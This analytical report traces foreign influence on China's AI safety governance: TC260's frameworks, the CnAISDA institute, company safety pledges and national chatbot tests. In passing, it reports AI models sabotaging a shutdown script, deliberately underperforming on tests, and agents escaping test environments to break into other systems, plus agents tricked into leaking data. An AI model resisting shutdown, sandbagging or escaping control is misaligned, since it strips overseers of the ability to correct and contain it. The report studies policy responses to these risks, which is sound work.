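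The likeliest source is a set of "red lines" that Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should cross. These included copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving its makers. All but the last have some counterpart in version 1.0, which appeared six months later. Foreign influence on this item is therefore "plausible", although Chinese scientists helped to write the red lines.

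Self-awareness is the one item that Western safety policies generally avoid, because a model could evade control without being conscious. The Chinese drafters included it anyway, perhaps because the public expects a rogue AI to be self-aware.

#### Agents and deceptive models

Version 3.0's list of agent risks resembles one published in December 2025 by OWASP, an international software security non-profit. OWASP's top ten risks for agents include "agent goal hijack", "identity and privilege abuse" and "memory and context poisoning". TC260's list also includes goal hijacking, memory pollution and, as the heading of its first item, the abuse of identity and permissions. Security engineers everywhere used such terms by 2026, so the drafters could have picked them up from many sources, including Chinese companies. The verdict for the list is "plausible", though the resemblance could easily be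 just shared jargon.

The three cases in the box on misbehaving models are easier to trace, even without names. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research reported that an OpenAI model had sabotaged a shutdown script, and other Western researchers had found models deliberately doing badly on tests. The third case fits the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Chinese commentators knew of it well before version 3.0 came out. In August 方跃's *AI 智能体失控风险* (2026), an article in the *Economic Observer*, discussed the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. China also had its own example, since The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the British AI Security Institute's test environment that same month.

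Like ChatGPT and the Florida lawsuit, these incidents gave the drafters evidence of a problem but not a policy for solving it. Foreign developers already had policies by then. For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has procedures for detecting "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. There is no sign that TC260 used them.

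Recursive self-improvement is a much older idea. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. OpenAI made self-improvement one of the main risks in its safety policy in April 2025, but a TC260 white paper had already raised the possibility of self-improving algorithms in 2019. The committee could have drawn on its own earlier paper, so borrowing is "not shown".

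#### Countermeasures

The remedies are harder to trace than the risks. Before the Bletchley summit, Britain's government published a paper that suggested removing training data likely to give models dangerous abilities, which is roughly what version 1.0 recommends for weapons. But Chinese developers already had to filter their training data for political reasons, under the draft standard of October 2023 and the rules it supported, so adding weapons to the filter was a small step. The off switch also has a clear foreign parallel, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a "stop" button for high-risk systems, but an off switch is an obvious idea. Borrowing is "not shown" for either remedy.

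The structure of TC260's framework does not follow an American model. It starts from a list of risks and gives remedies for each, whereas the risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 is organised around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. TC260's "derivative" category overlaps with the "systemic risks" in the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a review by scientists from many countries, including China. Both cover jobs and the environment. But the report classes loss of control as a malfunction, while TC260 puts the worst cases with the effects on society.

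### What the drafters and official commentators acknowledge

Version 1.0 cites no foreign risk document. Its stated purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Version 3.0 is based on the two earlier versions, according to its preface. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the contributors as companies and Chinese institutes, including two institutes linked to the CAC.

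Official commentators say a little more about foreign practice. Hong Yanqing, the legal scholar who sits on TC260, wrote that version 2.0 brings China's measures into line with international practice. According to Jiang, his example was the labelling of AI-generated content, on which he compared China with the United States and the EU. This is the most explicit acknowledgement of foreign practice, but China had its own earlier rule on labelling. On existential risk, Hong said only that the framework had brought it into policy, and did not mention where the idea came from.

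CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has credited both foreign sources and its own research. In the preface to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risk, it said it had drawn widely on international experience. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), it named its own earlier papers, from 2021 onwards, as the foundation. Both statements can be true. The 2024 report appeared three months after version 1.0 of TC260's framework, so it shows how openly a Chinese institution will discuss foreign sources, not which sources TC260 used.

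METR published its sample policy in simplified Chinese as well as English and French. By 2025, Chinese experts could read about developers' safety policies without knowing English, but this is evidence only that they had access.

### Risks that foreign lists leave out

Much of the framework has no close counterpart in the foreign documents. Version 1.0 lists threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI in "cognitive warfare", including social media bots that gain the power to set the public agenda. Western governments worry about disinformation too, but they don't usually have an official ideology to protect. Version 1.0 also lists the risk that AI will change traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

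Version 1.0 also lists a supply chain risk. All AI companies depend on chips and software from abroad, and it warns that "certain countries" may cut off supplies through export restrictions. Version 3.0 repeats nearly the same warning and adds services to the supplies at risk. No American list would include American export controls as an AI safety risk. Including them is more natural in Chinese, because the word *anquan* can cover a chip embargo, a forbidden political statement and an AI that escapes control.

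### Why the framework came to include catastrophe

Chinese scientists' own concern about catastrophic risk partly explains its place in the frameworks. Shortly after version 1.0 came out, China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that prominent scientists and members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, had recently acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity. The concern has since spread to less prominent authors. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026) uses mathematical logic to distinguish systems that engineers can prove safe in advance from those whose dangers may show up only in operation, or not reliably even then. For the harder cases, it proposes external controls, including a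 "civilisation-level" kill switch.

This concern is difficult to separate from foreign ideas. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Xue Lan, an influential policy scholar at Tsinghua University, signed a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme AI risks with the Canada-based AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. If Yao's views reached TC260, calling them either Chinese or imported would be artificial.

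The party's interest in control partly explains why officials were receptive. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and version 1.0 of the framework followed two months later. That call explains the timing better than any foreign document does, and the interest in control also explains the items on ideology. But a party that mainly wanted to control speech had no particular reason to describe bioweapons in the words of an American president's order.

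The most cynical explanation is that the drafters had foreign audiences in mind, and it has some support. TC260 translates each version into English, and version 3.0 gives a role to the new World AI Cooperation Organization. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped draft the framework, presents China's approach as a practical reference for the world and stresses help for developing countries.

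Sheehan and Singer nonetheless think version 2.0 was mainly for domestic use. China released it at a domestic event, then promoted a different initiative at the UN General Assembly a week later. TC260 also soon began recruiting organisations to draft a standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer's argument is persuasive, because a text meant only to impress foreigners wouldn't need nine pages on managing agents' permissions, memory and tools. A few sentences on catastrophic risk might still be there for show.

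### When Washington dropped its safety order

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so the American text that the Chinese drafters seem to have used was no longer policy when they wrote version 2.0. They still expanded their coverage of catastrophic risk in 2025 and again in 2026, which suggests that their interest in the subject did not depend on the US government's example.

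The passage on weapons also changed. In version 2.0, as Jiang quotes it, the people who might "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" weapons are "extremists or terrorists" rather than non-experts. The passage keeps three of the four verbs from the American text but now has its own account of how knowledge about weapons gets into a model. The drafters had apparently adopted the idea and no longer needed the American text to express it.

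Their persistence doesn't show that the idea originated in China, because a country can keep a borrowed policy after its source abandons it. The US government also wasn't the only foreign source. Google DeepMind published its revised safety policy two weeks after the revocation, and the EU finished its code of practice for developers in July 2025. The Trump administration kept part of the agenda too, and its AI plan that month called for testing the most capable models for risks involving weapons and cyberattacks.

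The American retreat may even have given Beijing a reason to write more, because it let China present itself as the responsible power. AI also changed a great deal between versions of the framework. Regardless of who was US president, a committee updating its list in September 2026 would have had to include agents that break into other companies' computers.

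## How China adapted the AI safety institute and company safety commitments

TC260's framework lists catastrophic risks, but it doesn't assign an institution to test for them or commit companies to limits. Foreign precedents for both existed when the first version came out in September 2024. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to decide in advance which risks would stop them from releasing a model. Chinese versions followed within six months, with much of the foreign wording but without government testers or a promise to withhold models that pose such risks.

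### The scholars behind the Chinese institute

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace the institute to a small group with contacts abroad and in government. Four names recur in their history, which draws on dozens of interviews:

- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, heads a centre at Tsinghua University that has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks.
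- Andrew Yao, the computer scientist, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species" and would not survive if they did nothing about it.
- Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council. He chaired the committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep it under human control.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction.

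In May 2023, Zeng and other Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Chinese and Western scientists signed an open letter in Oxford calling for coordinated research and governance. It was the first statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series Yao helps convene. The series also produced the Beijing "red lines" of March 2024.

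Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, despite controversy at home. The British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes at the summit. Singer and colleagues write that the institutes gave the Chinese scholars a reason to want their own, since having one would let them take part in more formal cooperation.

In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of an AI safety institute after the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised it. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) found little sign of government involvement in the network and reported that it was unclear whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website. After the party leadership called for AI safety supervision in July, competing groups in Beijing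 and Shanghai set up institutions, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's institute.

At a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Xue introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent China in talks with other countries' institutes, according to the organisers' account, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that the summit's official list of side events used a similar description.

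Borrowing is "documented" for the idea of a national AI safety institute, because one of the founders defined the Chinese body by reference to the foreign ones. Xue also said that CnAISDA was there to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes this as a familiar pattern, in which Chinese officials launch a domestic project in the party's own language before they join an international effort, because an idea needs Chinese roots to last. If Singer is right, a Chinese document's claim that an idea is domestic is only weak evidence that it wasn't borrowed.

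### What the Chinese institute leaves out

The table compares CnAISDA with the British and American institutes, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Part of the science ministry | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Coalition of eight existing institutions; unclear place in the bureaucracy |
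| Staff and money | Over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year (2025) | Staff within NIST; calls for much more funding | No staff or budget of its own (October 2025) |
| Testing | Tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks | Tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers | Does no testing itself; some members do |
| Role abroad | Works with other institutes as well as testing | First chair of the international network of institutes | Main function |

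The Chinese founders dropped testing by a dedicated government body. There was no enforcement power to drop, because neither foreign institute can stop a company from releasing a model. The American institute has had trouble keeping even its limited role. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, an analysis of the planned American-Chinese talks on AI safety, the White House forced out the institute's new head four days into the job in April 2026. In June, officials reportedly told the institute to pause publication of its evaluations.

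CnAISDA's members have the skills to test models. They include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had all run safety evaluations before CnAISDA launched. A few of these evaluations resembled foreign tests, for example by checking whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. But the members still run their evaluations separately.

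#### Why a network

CnAISDA's Chinese name includes the word for "network". Singer and colleagues think the network structure spared the government from picking a winner among institutions that all had some claim to the role. The members gained status abroad but no authority over one another or over AI companies. The government also committed itself to very little, since it can later create a proper testing agency without abolishing CnAISDA or taking powers away from it.

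For months the government didn't confirm that it supported CnAISDA. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that the first official to confirm the support publicly was Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, in July 2025.

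China is unlikely to have borrowed the network form from Canada, France or India, which also built their institutes out of existing organisations. Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 that already referred to a Chinese "research network". Canada launched its institute that November, and France and India announced theirs in January 2025. Borrowing is "not shown" for the network form, and rivalry between Chinese institutions explains it well enough.

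The founders also put economic development in the organization's name, while the original names of the British and American institutes didn't mention it. The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. One of the eight members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or represent industry.

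The founding text also differs between languages. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes early warning about such systems but has no word for "threshold". The difference may be a translator's choice, but a threshold is more demanding because someone has to decide where to set it.

#### Spread without a treaty

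Many AI policy experts think countries will need a treaty to deal with the shared dangers of AI. Singer and colleagues offer CnAISDA as evidence that ideas about safety can also spread informally, when people inside a country adapt them to its own interests and institutions. They are right in the sense that no agreement required China to set up an institute. But governments were still heavily involved. The British government invited China to Bletchley, and the institute's main purpose is to deal with bodies that other governments created.

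Singer and colleagues also doubt that the government backed CnAISDA mainly out of concern about safety. They think the leadership mostly wanted a part in international discussions, and that its immediate priority at home was economic growth. This would explain why China adopted the foreign model's diplomatic role but not its testing role. Having a body to represent it abroad gives Beijing influence with almost no downside, but testing Chinese models might embarrass or delay the companies it relies on for growth.

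There is some evidence of real concern about AI risks among China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented" risks and called for systems to monitor them, give warning and respond to emergencies. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed that session, said publicly in July that humans might be unable to predict or control AI in charge of its own training. Both statements came after the launch in Paris, so they can't show why the government supported it.

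#### CnAISDA's record

CnAISDA held its first large public event, a three-hour session, at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. It was the conference's first main session focused on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Three months later, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) concluded that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action.

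CnAISDA's leaders have since gained more influence over standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards group, and that Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its four vice-chairs. CnAISDA's website lists both men among its leaders. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou proposed that countries explore ways to recognise each other's test results. The leaders' influence over standards could matter more than CnAISDA's own events, because standards carry so much weight in Chinese regulation.

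In July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on how to evaluate frontier models. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of British and American delegations. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should play, which suggests that the question was still open seventeen months after CnAISDA's launch. According to the Asia Society, China in mid-2026 still had no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

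### The December 2024 pledge

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary promises by AI developers. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen, though the organisers had approached others. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

By then China had its own pledge. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance, which CAICT leads, had earlier worked on recommendation algorithms. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, but not Moonshot.

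The table pairs each of the pledge's six clauses with the closest promise in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). "Red-teaming" means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

| Chinese clause | Nearest Seoul promise | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create safety teams, name a leader, manage risk at every stage and define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Assign roles and resources; assess risk at every stage; set thresholds for intolerable risk | No explanation of "baselines" or of what follows if a model crosses one; adds safeguards for open-source releases |
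| 2. Test models before each release or update, including by red-teaming | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | No mention of severe threats or outside testers; adds reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance |
| 3. Protect training data and users' data | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Concerned with privacy, business secrets and tampering with data |
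| 4. Stage mock attacks on software and hardware; plan for incidents | Invest in cybersecurity; encourage outsiders to report flaws | More detail on incidents; no role for outsiders |
| 5. Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, fields of use and limitations | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses; publish a safety framework | No safety framework |
| 6. Research frontier risks, share the findings and help with society's "most pressing challenges" | Research risks to society; help with "the world's greatest challenges" | Names AI agents and robots |

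The last clause is the best evidence that the drafters used the Seoul text. A promise to solve the world's problems is unusual in a safety pledge, and both documents put it at the end of a list, right after a promise to research risks.

A revised version of the Chinese pledge, which CnAISDA released at its July 2025 session, adds a seventh clause that commits companies to exchange best practices in "risk identification, assessment, and mitigation". The Seoul text uses the same three nouns in the same order, also in a sentence about contributing to best practice. Risk experts often group these words, so this match is weaker evidence of borrowing than the clause about the world's problems.

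Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge, and the pledge's wording supports his view. The drafters also had easy access to the commitments, since Zhipu had signed them. But no drafter has confirmed the source, so borrowing is "plausible" for the pledge itself.

CAICT's next step is a "documented" case of borrowing. It asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and cited two American policies as references, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

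#### The missing promise to stop

The Seoul commitments centre on a procedure that the Chinese pledge lacks. A company says beforehand what level of risk it would find intolerable, checks how close its models are to that level, and explains what it will do if one reaches it. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk back down. It also promises to publish all this in a safety framework.

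Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards don't reliably prevent this. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer should already have published a threshold for this kind of risk, and would have to withhold the model if the risk exceeded it. If it had signed only the Chinese pledge, it would have to test the model and inform the public of "potential risks". It could then release the model without breaking the pledge, unless it had chosen to define a "baseline" that ruled this out.

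Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show its support for AI. That fits the government's treatment of CnAISDA. The July 2025 revision didn't add red lines either. It added the assessment of misuse in unspecified "high-risk scenarios" and removed the earlier references to agents and robots. Five more companies joined, including the telecoms equipment maker ZTE.

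China's company commitments may leave out the Seoul promise to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images because Chinese law already required this.

### A Chinese framework with red lines

China does have a document with thresholds, but no company has made it a promise. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for any developer of general-purpose models. Concordia AI's account of the conference, which is a co-author's description, says that it covers seven areas of risk:

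- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical dangers
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The guide has red lines that a model should not cross and early warning indicators that show when a model is getting close to them. Its steps begin with identifying risks and setting thresholds, followed by testing, safeguards and internal governance.

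This is much closer to foreign developers' policies than anything in the December pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also define dangerous capabilities in advance, test for them and tie safeguards to the results. But the guide doesn't copy any one of their policies. For example, it includes persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its policy's list of tracked risks three months earlier. Zhou, the laboratory's director, had also proposed warning lines and red lines in 2024 as part of his "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve in proportion to capability.

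The foreign ideas had an obvious route to China through Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, Tse described working with the Centre for the Governance of AI when it was at Oxford, and advising OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models. He then returned to Beijing and founded Concordia AI, which now helps Chinese companies write safety frameworks. Borrowing is "plausible" for the guide as a whole, since Tse didn't say which policies it drew on. It is "documented" for one of the laboratory's model evaluation tools, because Elmgren and colleagues report that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's software.

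The main change is in who makes the commitment. In a safety policy, a developer states what it will do with its own models, so outsiders can accuse it of breaking its word. The Shanghai guide recommends limits for an entire industry, and a Chinese company can ignore them without breaking a promise.

### What did the companies mean by "safety"?

Singer wrote in January 2025 that a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards had emerged among leading developers in China and the United States. His main evidence was the "strong similarity" between the December pledge and the Seoul commitments. That summer, the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, used the pledge as its main example of "imagined convergence". It read Singer as saying that the two AI communities think similarly, which is a broader claim than the one he made about the texts.

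The China Media Project's objection relies on how China's content standards use *anquan*, the word for both safety and security. Standards that took effect in November 2025 require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. They list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories helped draft the standards. Sample questions linked to the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The China Media Project concluded that the companies probably understood the pledge the same way, with political security first.

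It also tested three Chinese chatbots by asking them to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's recommended some but added official talking points. This shows that political control affects what these models say, but it doesn't show what the companies meant by the pledge.

The pledge's text supports neither reading very well. Singer writes that both documents commit companies to red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the word "severe" doesn't appear in the Chinese one. Nor does it mention catastrophe, weapons or any point at which a company must stop. Its closest language is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, in the same sentence as bias and discrimination.

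But the pledge doesn't mention socialist values, national unity or public opinion either. Its promise to prevent "unauthorized outputs" probably refers to leaks rather than political content, because it appears in the clause on data security, between access controls and privacy. Most of the text is about making AI products reliable and hard to hack. Singer is probably right about where the wording came from, but the wording is poor evidence that the signatories shared Western developers' worries about catastrophe.

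The China Media Project has the stronger case on what companies were likely to do, because the pledge lets them decide what to test for and the content standards do not. A later report from CAICT, which promotes the pledge, supports this view. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the November 2025 report found that foreign safety tests tended to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, but rated the risk a "medium-low" priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term.

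## Whether borrowing reaches safety testing and company practice

Before a chatbot can reach the Chinese public, its developer has to show regulators that the model passes a safety assessment. Neither American nor EU law requires this for an ordinary chatbot. Chinese regulators could therefore check whether a model can deceive its makers or help someone build a weapon by adding questions to the existing assessment. The national standard for the assessment still has no such questions, although TC260 named both risks in February 2024.

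### What a chatbot must pass

The draft standard of October 2023 went through two more versions before it became a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purpose is to support registration. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by the Georgetown think tank, gives the current requirements:

1. The developer samples each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the source is off limits. The developer samples again after collecting the data.
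2. The developer filters all the data. People then check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.
3. The developer puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model for people to judge, and at least 1,000 for software to judge. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable each time.
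4. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set, and no more than 5 percent in another. The developer draws at least 300 questions for each.

The limits have hardly changed since 2023. The 96 percent pass mark is equivalent to the old 4 percent limit on objectionable data, and the pass mark for answers is still 90 percent.

The questions that a model must not refuse cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid politics altogether, because the chatbot has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

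An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five concern business misconduct such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The developer must write at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks, but only 20 for each of the others.

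The items closest to catastrophic risk are the promotion of terrorism and harm to national security. A developer could write a question about nerve gas under either heading, but the standard doesn't require one.

The pass mark would also be too low for such questions, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for insulting or inaccurate answers, which each do limited harm, but a single working recipe for a nerve agent could kill many people. And because the test covers only replies to questions, it wouldn't show whether an AI agent could copy itself to another computer.

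The standard includes some ordinary cybersecurity requirements. Developers must look for hidden backdoors in their models, audit open-source code, and separate training computers from those that serve users. But CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concluded that the 2024 draft was mainly about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, which includes pornography and defamation as well as criticism of the party. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites newer research that also found political requirements built into the technical standards.

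How closely companies follow the standard is less certain. CSET doubts that all of them will heed it while rushing to release new models. The doubt seems most justified for training data, which outsiders rarely see, whereas regulators can check a chatbot's answers by asking it questions.

Borrowing is "not shown" for this test. No one has traced it to a foreign model, and China's long history of controlling online content explains it well.

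### The clause on long-term risks

The February 2024 version, a TC260 technical document, briefly addressed risks beyond content. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, Ng explains that the document advised providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, naming deception, self-replication, self-modification, and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. It included no instructions for testing for any of these risks.

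Three months later, the first draft of the national standard left out the long-term risks. TC260 included similar risks in its voluntary framework that September, but the final standard of April 2025 didn't add them to its list of 31 risks. The long-term risks therefore moved from a document that guided companies' self-assessments to one that companies don't have to follow.

The drafters almost certainly saw the clause, because they based the national standard on the February document. They also had relevant expertise, since the main drafters listed include a Yang Min, apparently the Fudan University computer scientist whose team builds tests for dangerous behaviour in AI agents. A more likely reason for leaving it out is that a national standard needs requirements an assessor can check, and in 2024 there were no agreed tests for deception or self-replication. Companies may also have objected.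 Both explanations are guesses, since TC260 has not published its reasons.

Foreign influence on the clause is plausible, because OpenAI had published its account of testing GPT-4 for self-replication a year earlier, and deception and weapons were already standard topics in Western work on AI safety. But the clause appeared the month before Chinese and Western scientists agreed their "red lines" in Beijing, so the red lines can't have been its source. This also weakens the case that they inspired the similar list in TC260's first framework, because the committee already had its own list by then.

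China's leaders soon gave officials more reason to look abroad. Xi co-edited the official study guide to the party's July 2024 decision on AI safety supervision. According to Ng, the guide referred favourably to the EU's AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American safety standards. This is unusually direct evidence that China's top leaders approved of foreign safety policy, but it doesn't show that any Chinese body adopted a foreign safety test.

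### Safety standards after the first framework

In January 2025 TC260 published a plan for standards to implement its framework. The standards and guides that followed have mostly dealt with dangers that companies already face.

The committee's guide to AI emergencies, issued in September 2025, covers harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks on AI systems, and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is in the second. Under the guide, companies should prepare response plans, hold drills, monitor their models and notify regulators of significant incidents. AI Safety in China found only brief references in the guide to AI-assisted cyberattacks, and none to weapons or loss of control.

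The guide closely follows China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents, so borrowing from abroad is "not shown". The guide's reporting channels could still be useful in a worse emergency, because a developer whose model had copied itself to outside servers would at least know which regulator to call.

WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is TC260's first standards group to deal only with AI safety. Previously, a group that also handled quantum computing did most of this work. WG9's vice-chairs are Wei Kai of CAICT and people from the national computer emergency centre, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

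Four days later, TC260 announced more practical priorities. Concordia AI lists them as risk grading, assessment of companies' security capabilities, AI companions, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Tests for dangerous capabilities could fit under several of these, but they are not a separate priority.

AI agents had become an urgent issue for a domestic reason. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and several agencies warned that attackers could trick it into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and posts about the manual on one social network drew over a million views. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

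The committee then published a 90-page report on agents in general. It describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are everyday problems, such as leaked data or an agent using a tool without permission. The report also proposes limiting agents' autonomy and letting people intervene. AI Safety in China sees some concern about loss of control in these proposals, but a company could also adopt both measures for ordinary reasons, such as to stop an agent from deleting company files.

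WG9 is active. At its second meeting, in May 2026, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

On 3 November 2026 the planning official who promised faster work on an AI law also announced safety standards and ethical norms covering AI's whole life cycle. Unlike the current test for public services, standards that broad could apply to a model that a company is still training or using only internally. But Caixin's account of the announcement lists no risks, tests or dates. Until drafts appear, the announcement is weak evidence that China will test for catastrophic risks.

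### Tests by state-backed institutes

CAICT has gone further than the standards committee, at least on paper. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests it launched in 2024. The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. The second adds agents, settings such as energy and finance, and a "frontier" category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

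Foreign influence on the frontier category is "plausible". Three months earlier, CAICT had published a comparison of Chinese and foreign safety tests, from which it learned what its own benchmark lacked.

CAICT has been slower to publish results. The results it published in 2025 covered only made-up answers and the security of coding models. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests planned for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks.

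The benchmark also puts little pressure on developers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register, with tests in June and July and certificates for participants afterwards. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, so customers can't tell which ones to avoid.

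Another state-led benchmark was in development by July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and made-up answers as the concerns behind it. These are real problems for anyone who uses a chatbot at work, but they are very different from the risk of bioweapons.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are closer to those of foreign developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applies the guide and its red lines, which the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. The tests cover cyberattacks, deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and one in the red zone should not be developed or released further. No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests, in 2025.

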